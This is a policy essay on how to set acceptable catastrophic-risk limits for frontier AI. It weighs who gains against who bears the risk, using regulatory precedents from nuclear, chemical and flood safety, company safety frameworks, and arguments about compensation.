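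Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, accept capability thresholds for now, because capabilities are much easier to measure than risks. But they recommend that companies first choose a risk limit and use it to help set the capability threshold. Suppose a company will add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of a deadly biological attack, and expects five groups a year to attempt one with its model's help. It reaches its limit when the model raises each group's chance of success by 1 in 50,000. If safeguards would stop nine groups in ten, the model could raise each group's chance by 1 in 5,000 before the company reached the same limit. (The figures are invented.)

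The natural place to consider who benefits is the first step, choosing the 1 in 10,000 figure, because it is a value judgement and every later step is an estimate of what would happen.

### Three ways to choose the number

Koessler and colleagues reviewed how regulators in other industries choose an acceptable level of risk and found three main methods: looking at the risks people already accept, copying other industries, and doing a cost-benefit analysis.

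British regulators have looked at the danger people accept from ordinary activities such as driving. Drivers themselves get much of the benefit of driving, so a limit based on it may be too loose for people who gain little from AI. American nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal. Nuclear and coal plants supply electricity to much the same customers, so the benefits roughly cancel out and regulators can compare the dangers. Frontier AI has no obvious alternative that would bring the same people the same benefits.

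Most regulators seem to copy limits from other industries or countries. Many limit any one person's risk of death to 1 in a million a year. Their limits for large accidents differ far more. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, British rules for transporting dangerous substances allow a yearly probability of 1 in a million, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels allow only 1 in 100 billion. A regulator who wanted to copy a limit for AI would have to choose between figures that differ by a factor of 100,000.

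Limits for industrial accidents also give strange results for much larger disasters. The Dutch nuclear limit falls with the square of the number of deaths, from 1 in 100,000 a year for ten deaths to 1 in a billion for 1,000. Extended to 8 billion deaths, it would be about 1 in 64 sextillion (6.4 × 10²²) a year, and no developer could show that it met such a limit. The limit falls this steeply because it reflects a special aversion to large accidents, and it would be the same if everyone at risk shared equally in the benefits.

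Koessler and colleagues think AI may need a systematic cost-benefit analysis because perhaps no other industry offers comparable benefits. Few regulators have done one. An exception is shipping, which has a method that ties the permitted number of deaths to revenue. Koessler and colleagues object that revenue would leave out many of AI's benefits, such as fundamental scientific advances. Counting these benefits would loosen the limit, even if none of them reached the people at risk. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that cost-benefit analysis suits frontier AI, because it deals poorly with high uncertainty, public goods and harms that can't be quantified.

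Koessler and colleagues let larger benefits justify a looser limit, but they don't discuss who should receive those benefits. This makes their approach close to the average test. They note that risk limits tend to favour general welfare over individual liberties, and that regulators can include other principles, such as fairness. As an example, they cite American rules for oil and gas facilities that set stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. Those rules protect especially vulnerable people, whether or not they gain anything from the facility. Koessler and colleagues also leave open which benefits should count, so a regulator could follow their method and count only benefits to the people exposed.

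They want regulators to consider benefits when setting a limit, but not to make further allowances for them when applying it. This would stop a company from arguing that its latest model is valuable enough to deserve an exception. But they also let a company keep a capability threshold that seems too loose according to its own risk estimates, if those capabilities bring substantial benefits. That exception is hard to defend when the company receives many of those benefits itself.

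### What companies have committed to

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria, which they based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Some described the harm they wanted to prevent. xAI named more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. But no company combined a severity with a probability, so outsiders could not tell whether a company would accept a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 100 million chance of such harm.

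The table gives Stelling and colleagues' findings for four of the companies.

| Company | Harm or risk it refers to | How rivals' systems affect its standards | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Catastrophic harm, with risks kept "below acceptable levels" | May require weaker safeguards if a rival with similar capabilities lacks them | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
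| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | May judge its safeguards against competitors' practices | Company leadership, though the board may reverse a decision |
| Google DeepMind | "Heightened risk of severe harm" | May consider how much risk it adds relative to competitors | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread fraud | Its threshold applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" the harm | A leadership team |

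These scores measure published promises, and a company's practice may be better or worse. The assessors work for SaferAI and disclose that it helped write one of the 12 frameworks, the one from the Emirati company G42.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that had been scored and dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further updates to its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Also in August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

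A rewrite can make a limit stricter, and OpenAI said its changes tightened its standards, but their timing is awkward. One of Koessler and colleagues' main arguments for risk limits is that committing in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. A company that revises its thresholds as its models reach them loses some of that protection, even if it has good reasons for each change.

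Some companies consider benefits. In its 2018 AI principles, Google promised to proceed with a risky application only where the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". Koessler and colleagues treat this as a very vague risk limit, though the word "substantially" makes it stricter than the average test. Ziosi and colleagues report that Meta pairs its risk assessments with benefit assessments, and that Anthropic weighed risks against benefits when it defined its deployment standards. But a company could meet any of these commitments by considering only total benefits and risks, without asking whether the people at risk share in the benefits.

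### Added risk and added benefit

When a company considers how much risk a new model adds, the result depends on what it compares the model with. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers compared new models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models.

For dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, it makes sense to count only the risk a model adds, because its developer is not responsible for attacks that would have happened anyway. But this becomes a problem when the comparison includes other AI systems. Suppose ten companies each release a model that adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, compared with the world just before its release. Each stays within an added-risk limit of 0.1 points, but together they raise the yearly chance by a full percentage point. Koessler and colleagues warn that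 the problem is worse if companies also count the systems they expect from rivals, because each might then behave recklessly if it expects the others to.

Anthropic's earlier framework allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival had already released a model with the same dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards. The stated reason was that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the American government to regulate it.

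A company that counts only the risk its model adds should also count only the benefit the model adds. Suppose a woman pays $20 a month for an AI service that is worth $100 a month to her. A second company releases a model worth $105 a month to her at the same price, and she switches. She is $5 a month better off, while the second company takes $20 a month in revenue from the first. The large consumer benefits measured so far come from having AI tools at all, so they can't justify releasing one more similar model. If the new model adds little risk because similar ones exist, its users probably gain little for the same reason, and most of its developer's gain may come from competitors.

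The same need to match harms with benefits arises when companies add up different risks. Ziosi and colleagues mention a principle from older industries, "globally at least equivalent", under which an organisation may accept a new risk if it has reduced another by at least as much. A developer might argue that its model prevents more deaths in hospitals than it causes through misuse. That would pass the average test applied to risk alone, but the patients the model saves may not be the people it endangers.

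### When the decision-maker also benefits

Citing Abrahamsen and Aven (2012), Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set risk limits, especially when a company's activities could harm outsiders. A developer that sets its own limit is both decision-maker and beneficiary, while most of the risk bearers have no say.

A company that sets its own risk limit can set it too loosely, even by the standard of someone who cares only about total costs and benefits. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a leak that would kill a neighbour and cost the owner $1 million in repairs. A better valve costs $200 a year and would halve the chance. The valve is worth $50 a year to the owner ($1 million ÷ 20,000) and, with a VSL of $10 million, $500 a year to the neighbour. An owner who considers only his own losses will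 not buy it, but a regulator using the average test would require it, because its total value of $550 a year is more than its cost. A regulator who also cared about the mismatch between who benefits and who bears the risk might demand more than the valve.

With some AI safeguards, the company pays and everyone its models might harm shares the protection. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead. OpenAI introduced it anyway and also paused some training for two weeks, so companies do sometimes hold back without a regulator's order. But these steps followed a breach that had already harmed another company and drawn public attention, so they are little evidence of how careful a company would be about a danger that nobody outside had noticed.

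The conflict is sharpest when a company uses a model internally before releasing it. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies often run their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know little about how they approve this use. The developer benefits from the model's help with its own research before the public can use it. Outsiders may still be exposed to risk, as Hugging Face was during OpenAI's tests.

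Some general methods of risk management can hide the conflict. One sets a limit by "risk-bearing capacity", meaning how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. That is a sensible way for a company to decide how much to borrow, but if the harm falls mainly on other people, it would protect the company more than the people bearing the risk.

Independent people inside a company could reduce the problem, but Stelling and colleagues found few with a clear role. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail, and seven of the 12 companies had not committed to internal audits of AI risk. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver had strong provisions for board oversight. Directors can restrain executives, but they generally act for the company, which is itself a beneficiary.

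### The case for letting companies decide

Companies know more than regulators about what their models can do and how people use them. AI also changes fast, so a fixed rule may soon require the wrong safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. If no authority has set a limit, a company's own is better than none. Koessler and colleagues agree that companies should define limits where regulators have not.

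Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, makes a related argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their models. This is a good reason to value careful developers, but it isn't enough to determine how much of the remaining risk other people should have to accept. Amodei himself proposes principles for legislation.

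Companies' expertise is mainly a reason to involve them in estimating risk. Levy and Perl suggest a way to separate that estimate from the choice of limit. A public authority would first set the acceptable probability of failure and the conditions in which the system must work. Statistical tests would then put an upper bound on the system's actual failure rate, without access to its internal workings. Levy and Perl demonstrate the idea on an automatic braking system. It would be much harder to apply to frontier AI, partly because their tests measure accidental failures and exclude deliberate attacks, so the tests could not cover misuse. But a regulator could keep the same division of labour and use other methods to estimate risk.

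The competition argument is stronger, because a careful company that stops alone may not benefit the public if a reckless one takes its place. This is a reason for a limit that binds every competitor, which no single company can impose.

Governments also have a stake in where the limit is set. A country with large AI companies gains jobs, tax revenue and military power from them, while a catastrophe could reach people in countries that gain much less. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit for AI may have to include harm anywhere in the world. A national regulator might do this and still answer only to its own voters. Levy and Perl report that US federal policy shifted in 2025 from safety-testing requirements towards competitiveness and innovation. Public authorities have a better claim to set limits than companies do, but that claim is weakest for people outside their borders.

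### Asking the people at risk

Decision-makers could use surveys and public panels to learn what risk people would accept. American nuclear regulators held public consultations on their safety goals, and Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals to use panels of different affected groups for AI. But Stelling and colleagues gave almost all of the companies zero for seeking outside guidance on how much risk to accept.

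A survey's wording would matter a great deal. The 1978 League of Women Voters survey asked only about overall benefits, so it could not show whether people cared who received them. A researcher could instead describe the same AI system to two randomly chosen groups, keeping the total benefit and the kind of catastrophe the same. One group would read that their households would receive an average share of the gains, and the other that nearly all the gains would go to people elsewhere. Participants in both groups would state the highest yearly probability of catastrophe they would accept.

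People are poor at judging very small probabilities, so neither group's answer may be a safe basis for a limit. The ratio between the two answers would be more useful. Both groups would face the same difficulty and have equal say over the system, so a large gap between their answers would suggest that people care who benefits as well as who decides.

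## How much should concentrated benefit tighten a borrowed limit?

Until someone runs such a survey, regulators who borrow a limit for frontier AI can allow for a mismatch between who benefits and who bears the risk in three ways. They can borrow only limits that already protect third parties, people who neither use the technology nor work with it for pay. They can take a looser limit and multiply it by a ratio found in existing regulation, such as the ratio of public to worker limits. Or they can calculate how much risk each group's own gain would justify.

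### Borrowing only from limits that protect third parties

Spouge and Skjong (2015) compared safety limits in transport, energy, industry and healthcare for the European Maritime Safety Agency in *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability*. They explain that regulators set lower risk limits for people who live or work near a port because those people get little or no benefit from the ships. Such a limit already accounts for the mismatch between who benefits and who bears the risk, so it needs no multiplier.

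Choosing among such limits is difficult. For people near chemical plants and similar sites, the highest permitted risk of death is 1 in 10,000 a year in Britain, 1 in 100,000 in Flanders and Hong Kong, and 1 in 1,000,000 in the Netherlands. These people presumably benefit about equally little in each place, so something else must explain most of the gap. Spouge and Skjong attribute part of it to differences in the legal duty to keep reducing risks below the maximum. A country that copied Britain's limit without this duty would have a looser rule than Britain's.

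Spouge and Skjong think that one industry can fairly easily borrow another's limits on each person's risk, as long as the people at risk have equally little control over it. They advise against borrowing limits on accidents that kill many people at once, because the benefits to society differ between industries. When the Dutch authorities applied their limits for industrial sites to Schiphol airport, the airport greatly exceeded them. Spouge and Skjong conclude that the limits did not suit an airport, not that the airport was too dangerous. That may be right, but any industry that exceeds a borrowed limit could make the same argument, so the argument needs evidence about who gains and how much.

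Borrowed limits can also require far more safety than an activity has ever had. In *The Concept of “Acceptable Risk” Applied to Road Safety Risk Level*, Tingvall estimates that limits from other settings would require road risks 100 to 1,000 times lower than today's. Tingvall thinks road users are mostly passive victims of the safety measures others choose for them, which is a reason to give them the same protection as people who live near a plant. But most road users gain from the traffic that endangers them, so someone who cares about the mismatch between who benefits and who bears the risk could accept a looser limit on the roads.

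### Multiplying a limit by a ratio

Limits for workers are usually 10 to 50 times those for the public. A regulator could divide the ICRP's limit for radiation workers by 20, but that just gives the public limit the ICRP already publishes. A ratio is only useful when the original field has no limit for third parties. The ratio then has to come from another field, where workers' pay, training and choice may be different.

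According to TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of an online engineering textbook, a Dutch committee on flood defences proposed multiplying a baseline risk of death of 1 in 10,000 a year by a "policy factor" that depends on the activity. The baseline is roughly the risk that young men face in traffic.

| Activity | Policy factor | Yearly limit | Choice | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain climbing | 100 | 1 in 100 | Voluntary | Direct |
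| Riding a motorcycle | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | Voluntary | Direct |
| Driving a car | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | Neutral | Direct |
| Living with flood risk | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | Involuntary | Some |
| Living near a factory or fuel station | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Involuntary | None |

Benefit alone may not explain the tenfold difference between floods and factories, even though both are involuntary risks. Climbing and motorcycling also differ tenfold, and the table describes their choice and benefit in the same words, so something else is affecting the factors. The committee derived the factors from accident statistics, assuming that the risks people have put up with are the ones society accepts.

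Starr made the same assumption when he concluded that accepted risk rises with the cube of the benefit. Otway and Cohen (1975) fitted new curves to his data in *Revealed Preferences*. They found that risk rose with the benefit to the power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and about six for involuntary ones, though only three usable data points supported the involuntary curve. Starr had also used miners' wages as evidence. When Otway and Cohen subtracted the $2 an hour that miners earned for their basic work, the remaining pay rose roughly in proportion to the danger.

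These results give very different multipliers. Suppose the people at risk from a new technology get a tenth of the benefit that people get in the field that supplied the limit. The new limit should be 10 times stricter if risk is proportional to benefit, 63 times stricter if it rises with the 1.8 power of benefit, 1,000 times stricter with Starr's cube and a million times stricter with the sixth power.

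### Why patients' tolerance gives no multiplier

Patients accept much larger risks than regulators allow for the public, but medicine has no standard limit that we could divide by a fixed number to set a limit for frontier AI. Spouge and Skjong list no maximum individual risk for healthcare.

Taking what patients accept in place of a limit doesn't help. The yearly risks that Crohn's patients accepted in one survey, 0.39 to 0.81 percent, are 39 to 81 times the British public limit of 1 in 10,000. Starting instead from the RotaShield vaccine, which officials stopped recommending over one or two bowel obstructions per 10,000 infants, would give a ratio of at most two. (The harms also differ in severity, which makes the ratios even less meaningful.)

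The ratio therefore depends mainly on which treatment someone picks. We can still use medicine's procedure of asking how much a particular person gains and how much risk that gain would justify.

### Calculating from each group's own gain

In a hypothetical society of 1,000 people, one technology exposes everyone to the same catastrophe. Its 10 owners gain $100,000 a year each, its 290 users gain $1,000 each, and the other 700 people gain $10 each because some goods are slightly cheaper. With a VSL of $10 million, each person's break-even risk is their yearly gain divided by $10 million.

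| Group | People | Gain per person | Break-even risk of death a year | Net result per person at a risk of 1.3 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 10 | $100,000 | 1 in 100 | +$98,703 |
| Users | 290 | $1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −$297 |
| Others | 700 | $10 | 1 in 1,000,000 | −$1,287 |
| Average | 1,000 | $1,297 | 1.3 in 10,000 | 0 |

A catastrophe shared by all three groups has only one probability, so the society can set only one limit and must decide whose gain should determine it. If each group faced a separate danger, a regulator could set three limits, much as radiation authorities set different limits for workers and the public.

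**Average gain.** The average test allows a risk of 1.3 in 10,000 a year. At that limit, 990 of the 1,000 people are worse off, and the owners' total gain equals everyone else's total loss. The owners' profits account for $1,000 of the $1,297 average benefit.

**Median gain.** If we line people up by how much they gain, the person in the middle gets $10, which gives a limit of 1 in 1,000,000. A majority vote would give the same result if everyone voted according to their own gain. But the median can change abruptly. If 210 of the others became users, the median would jump to $1,000 and the limit would become 100 times looser, though the remaining 490 people would be no better off. The average would rise only from $1,297 to $1,505.

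**Lowest gain.** This person-by-person test also gives a limit of 1 in 1,000,000 here, but the limit doesn't change when other people start to benefit. Fischhoff defends this rule, calling a technology acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. Economists often defend the average test by saying that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Fischhoff points out that the winners don't have to pay compensation, and that the losers may fear they will routinely lose.

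A compromise is to leave out the owners' gains, because the owners decide whether to go ahead. The other 990 people gain $300 on average, which gives a limit of 3 in 100,000. This prevents the owners' profits from loosening the limit, but the 700 people who gain the least would still lose $290 each.

Concentrated benefit therefore makes the limit about 4 times tighter than under the average test if we leave out the owners, and about 130 times tighter if we use the lowest gain. The VSL matters much less. Spouge and Skjong recommend about $7 million, with a range of $4 million to $8 million for testing the results, so varying it within that range changes a limit by at most a factor of two.

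When a catastrophe would be shared, the best starting point for setting the limit seems to be the gain of the people who benefit least, because they cannot move away or refuse the risk. How strictly to apply this standard depends on the objections below.

Regulators can also run the calculation in reverse to check a borrowed limit. If personal gain were the only justification for the British public limit of 1 in 10,000, a neighbour would have to gain at least $1,000 a year. The Flemish limit would require a gain of at least $100, and the Dutch limit $10. A regulator who borrowed the British limit for the imaginary society would protect users adequately but allow a risk 100 times too high for non-users.

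### From one person's risk to the whole world

The same limit on each person's risk permits far more deaths in a world of 8 billion people than in a society of 1,000. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying in it equals the probability that it happens. The table applies the limits from the imaginary society to the whole world.

| Yearly limit | Chance of catastrophe in a century | Expected deaths a year |
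|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (owners' gain) | 63% | 80 million |
| 1.3 in 10,000 (average gain) | 1.3% | 1.04 million |
| 1 in 10,000 (users' gain) | 1% | 800,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (lowest gain) | 0.01% | 8,000 |

For one person, a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year sounds modest. TU Delft calculates that facing it throughout life would shorten life expectancy by 117 days, compared with one day for a risk of 1 in 1,000,000. For humanity, the same annual risk means about a 1 percent chance of extinction every century. The 800,000 deaths are an average over many possible futures, in which nobody would die in almost every year but everyone might die in one.

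Some catastrophes would kill only part of the population. To find the allowed yearly chance of a flood, the Dutch flood engineers divide the limit on a person's yearly risk of death by the chance that a flood would kill that person. If the limit is 1 in 100,000 and the chance of dying in a flood is 1 in 10, the rule allows one flood in 10,000 years. By the same rule, a personal limit of 1 in 1,000,000 a year would allow a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of a pandemic that killed 1 percent of humanity. Because that would be 80 million deaths, a regulator might well want a separate limit on large disasters.

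A limit for all frontier AI also covers every company and every kind of danger combined. Koessler and colleagues note that American launch regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast, then replaced them with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000, which is about the same total. Conversely, if five AI developers split a limit of 1 in 10,000 equally, and each divided its share equally between misuse and loss of control, each developer would have a limit of 1 in 100,000 for each danger.

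### Where the value of a statistical life breaks down

The VSL works only for small probabilities, and the owners' break-even risk of 1 in 100 a year is not small. An owner who faced that risk every year would have only about a two in three chance of surviving for 40 years, and might want far more than $100,000 a year in return. So this estimate of their break-even risk is probably too high, but that doesn't affect the limit if the regulator uses the lowest gain.

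The VSL is even less reliable when everyone would die together. Researchers estimate it from the extra pay for dangerous jobs, or by asking people what they would pay to reduce their own risk. A miner who accepts a dangerous job expects his children and his town to survive him. His wage doesn't reflect how much more he would want if the same accident would kill them too. Anyone who cares about other people or the future would presumably accept less risk of extinction than the calculation allows, but we can't use the VSL to estimate how much less.

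At $10 million each, 8 billion lives come to $80 quadrillion, more than 600 times the world's annual output and more than anyone could pay or receive. The calculated limits are best treated as upper bounds, based only on each person's gain and risk of their own death.

The VSL also varies between countries. In Spouge and Skjong's survey, road authorities in the European Union used values from $0.1 million to $4.3 million, while the American figure was $9.1 million. Part of the difference reflects national income. If a regulator used a VSL of $1 million for the 700 others because they were poor, their $10 gain would justify a risk of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000,000. The poorest people would then be the least protected. Using the same VSL for everyone avoids this but is a moral choice, because some poor people might accept the higher risk for $10.

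### Counting the same reason twice

The Dutch committee gave factories a policy factor of 0.01 because neighbours bear the risk involuntarily and get no benefit from it. If a regulator borrowed the resulting limit for AI and then tightened it because most people gain little, they would be counting the lack of benefit twice.

The mistake is easier to make with the British limits, because they don't separate benefit from choice. Suppose the tenfold gap between workers and the public consists of a factor of 5 for choice and 2 for benefit. If a regulator divided the public limit by ten again to allow for mismatch, choice would count for a factor of 25 and benefit for 4. The limit would fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 without any new reason.

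Further tightening is justified if the people who bear AI's risk gain even less than the people the original limit protects. If a plant's neighbours gain $200 a year and most people gain $10 from AI, a limit based on gains should be 20 times stricter for AI. The neighbours' actual gain is hard to find because regulators rarely publish their estimates of it. Fischhoff complains that nobody can judge whether a standard strikes a reasonable balance if the standard never mentions the benefits.

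Objections to the scale of a disaster can also overlap with objections to lack of choice. People seem to be more upset by one accident that kills 100 people than by 100 accidents that each kill one. But Spouge and Skjong cite surveys in which the public did not want to give large accidents extra weight once researchers had removed the effects of blame and lack of control. If that is right, some of the apparent special fear of disasters is an objection to unchosen risk, and a regulator who tightens a limit once for scale and again for lack of choice may be counting part of that objection twice. However, surveys about ordinary accidents are weak evidence about extinction, which has other features that people may reasonably want to avoid.

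### Does the person who gains least get a veto?

Suppose the technology in the imaginary society carries a risk of 1 in 20,000 a year, an expected harm of $500 per person. A limit based on the lowest gain would block it. That would save the 700 others $490 each, or $343,000 in total, and cost the owners and users $1.14 million. This might be acceptable for the sake of 700 people, but the rule would apply even if only one person stood to lose. A hermit who gained nothing would have a break-even risk of zero, so the rule would block any technology that endangered him.

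People with a veto might also exaggerate what it would take for them to agree. Fischhoff expects that well-informed people would demand as much as the technology could provide. He would therefore have a representative group of citizens, with time and help to think the matter through, set general standards for acceptable combinations of risk and benefit, rather than let individuals vote on each technology. Technical staff would then apply the standards to estimates of who gains and who is at risk.

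The standards would also leave out unreasonable attitudes to risk. Fischhoff's example is someone who risks malnutrition to avoid tiny traces of pesticide. This deals with the worry about excessively cautious people, but not with the case of the hermit, who may have ordinary attitudes to risk but get no benefit.

Fischhoff's procedure deals with the hermit differently. Before comparing risks and benefits, regulators would work out which risks are so small that people want nothing in return for bearing them. If that level were 1 in 1,000,000 a year, which British regulators consider broadly acceptable, the hermit could not block anything safer, and his limit would be the same as the limit for people who gain $10.

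This answer is good for ordinary hazards but less convincing for extinction. Fischhoff himself warns that people may seem to ignore a small risk only because they have never heard of it. Someone who doesn't mind a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of dying in a factory accident might still object to the same chance of everyone dying.

When a technology fails the test, Fischhoff would also leave the decision to political debate rather than ban it. The technology's promoters would have to offer better terms or show why they deserve an exception. The people who gain least could force the promoters to justify themselves but couldn't stop a project on their own. The 1,000-person society could still approve a very valuable technology above the limit, as long as it admitted that 700 people would be worse off.

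Another objection is that official ideas of fairness concern how risks are spread, not how benefits are. Spouge and Skjong summarise the usual principle as not concentrating risks unduly on particular people or communities. They describe a British advisory committee that saw no fundamental limit to a country's total risk from transporting dangerous goods, as long as the benefits were large and the risks were not too concentrated. A risk of human extinction is spread evenly across everyone, so by this standard concentrated benefit gives no reason to tighten the limit. But official practice varies, and the ICRP's planning limits do take account of who benefits.

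### How much would a strict limit cost?

TU Delft notes that rules can be too strict as well as too lenient. Safety spending can even cause deaths if it takes money from healthcare, a possibility Spouge and Skjong discuss when explaining how analysts value safety. With AI, the most serious harm from overly strict rules could be cures that arrive late or never.

Suppose an AI system would discover treatments that save a million lives a year, but would also have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone. If a limit of 1 in 1,000,000 made developers abandon the system permanently, the limit would prevent 800,000 expected deaths a year, but the million people a year whom the treatments would have saved would die. Counting only people alive today, humanity would be worse off.

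The result changes if the limit only causes a delay. Suppose developers need one year to make the system safe enough, and then release it with the same treatments. The delay causes a one-time loss of a million lives. The lower risk prevents 800,000 expected deaths in the first year and 792,000 in each later year, so during the second year the strict limit begins to save more lives than it loses overall. The objection is therefore strongest when developers have no reasonable way to meet a limit.

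A strict limit is also harder to test. Suppose experts put the risk between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000 a year. That whole range meets the limit based on average gain, but only part of it meets the limit of 1 in 1,000,000. Fischhoff suggests that regulators decide in advance how confident they need to be, for example 95 percent sure that benefits outweigh risks. Koessler and colleagues describe the underlying choice as balancing the error of allowing something too dangerous against the error of blocking something safe enough. Ziosi and colleagues mention robust decision making, a method from climate and disaster planning that compares options across many plausible futures instead of relying on a single best estimate. It could show whether a delay is still worthwhile if the cures turn out to be worth less or the danger smaller than expected.

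The regulator can avoid part of this loss by counting health benefits properly. Saving a million people a year in a world of 8 billion gives the average person a 1 in 8,000 chance of being saved each year. If everyone had that chance, even people who gained only $10 in other ways would benefit overall at a risk of 1 in 10,000. A limit based on the lowest gain would then allow the system, as long as the regulator counted the health benefit as well as the $10.

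The conflict remains if the cures reach only some people. A sick woman who could afford the treatment might die because of a limit set to protect a neighbour who could not. Without the limit, the neighbour would bear a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year for cures she will never receive. Using the lowest gain favours the neighbour, while the average test favours the sick woman if enough other patients would also benefit.

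## Could sharing the gains or paying people for the risk justify a looser limit?

Transferring some of the benefit can address a mismatch between who benefits and who bears the risk. The owner of the chemical plant could pay his neighbour $1,000 out of his $4,800. The neighbour would then gain $1,200 against an expected harm of $1,000, and the owner would still be $3,800 ahead. The plant would pass the person-by-person test without becoming safer, and the neighbour's break-even risk would rise from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 8,300.

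Sharing the gains can raise the limit only so far, because it divides a fixed total. In the imaginary society of 1,000 people, equal sharing would raise the lowest justified risk from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1.3 in 10,000 a year, the same as the limit under the average test.

The owner could also promise compensation after a leak instead of paying beforehand. A 1 in 10,000 chance of owing $10 million costs him the same $1,000 on average. But the neighbour would never receive the money, because it is owed only if there is a leak, and a leak would kill him.

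### Nozick on paying for risk

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick asks why we forbid people to harm others at all, when we could allow it as long as they compensate their victims. Part of his answer is that requiring only full compensation would divide the gains arbitrarily and unfairly. Full compensation leaves the victim no worse off than if nothing had happened. Market compensation is what the victim would have got by bargaining beforehand, and it is usually more. The plant's neighbour would accept anything above $800, and the owner would pay up to $4,800. If the law requires only full compensation, the neighbour gets $800 and the owner keeps the whole $4,000 gain.

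He also points to fear. Someone might envy a man who got $2,000 for a broken arm. She would feel differently if a stranger told her he might break her arm next month and would pay her $2,000 if he did. He would compensate the people he injured, but not everyone else who had spent the month afraid.

Nozick does not want to forbid every harm that the victim has not agreed to, because finding the people affected and bargaining with them can be impossible or very expensive. For risky acts he considers three rules:

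1. Forbid the act, even if the person responsible offers to pay.
2. Allow it if he compensates the people he actually harms.
3. Allow it if he pays everyone he puts at risk, whether or not the harm occurs.

The second rule is much cheaper to run. Nozick says death is the hardest case, and that if nothing can compensate for it, paying everyone exposed may be the next best option. He also describes a market that would turn the second rule into the third. While alive, the neighbour could sell his estate's claim to the $10 million the owner would owe it. A company that bought many such claims would pay him at most $1,000 for his.

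That market needs a buyer who expects to survive to collect and an owner who can pay. Nobody would buy a right to compensation for human extinction, and even a smaller catastrophe could ruin the company responsible. At a VSL of $10 million, compensation for a million deaths would be $10 trillion, nearly four times the combined valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that once an award would bankrupt a company and exhaust its insurance, the company has no financial reason to prevent greater harm.

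Nozick raised a version of this problem about people who cannot afford to pay for the accidents they might cause. Stopping them restricts some who would never have hurt anyone, but letting them go ahead leaves the people they do hurt without full compensation.

### What nuclear power pays, and to whom

American electricity companies were largely unwilling to build reactors without affordable insurance, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which makes reactor owners carry insurance and caps what they owe after an accident. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of July 2025:

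| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Second | All the reactor owners in the pool | Up to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors, or $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, if a court finds that the first two layers may not be enough | Up to about $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million |
| Beyond the cap | Congress decides whether to provide more relief | Not fixed |

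The fixed amounts come to just over $16 billion, enough to compensate for about 1,600 deaths at a VSL of $10 million if nobody claimed for injuries, evacuation or land. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that the act does not specify a source for money above the cap. Owners pay the second layer in instalments of at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so victims might wait more than six years for all of it. They could not claim on their own property insurance in the meantime, because American policies exclude nuclear accidents.

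No accident has yet gone beyond the first layer. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. This is good evidence that the system handles modest accidents well, but it doesn't show how the system would handle very large ones. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* observes that policy limits shield the insurers from catastrophic losses. The Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear liability, also relies on layers: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national level and €300 million backed by the member states together, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026).

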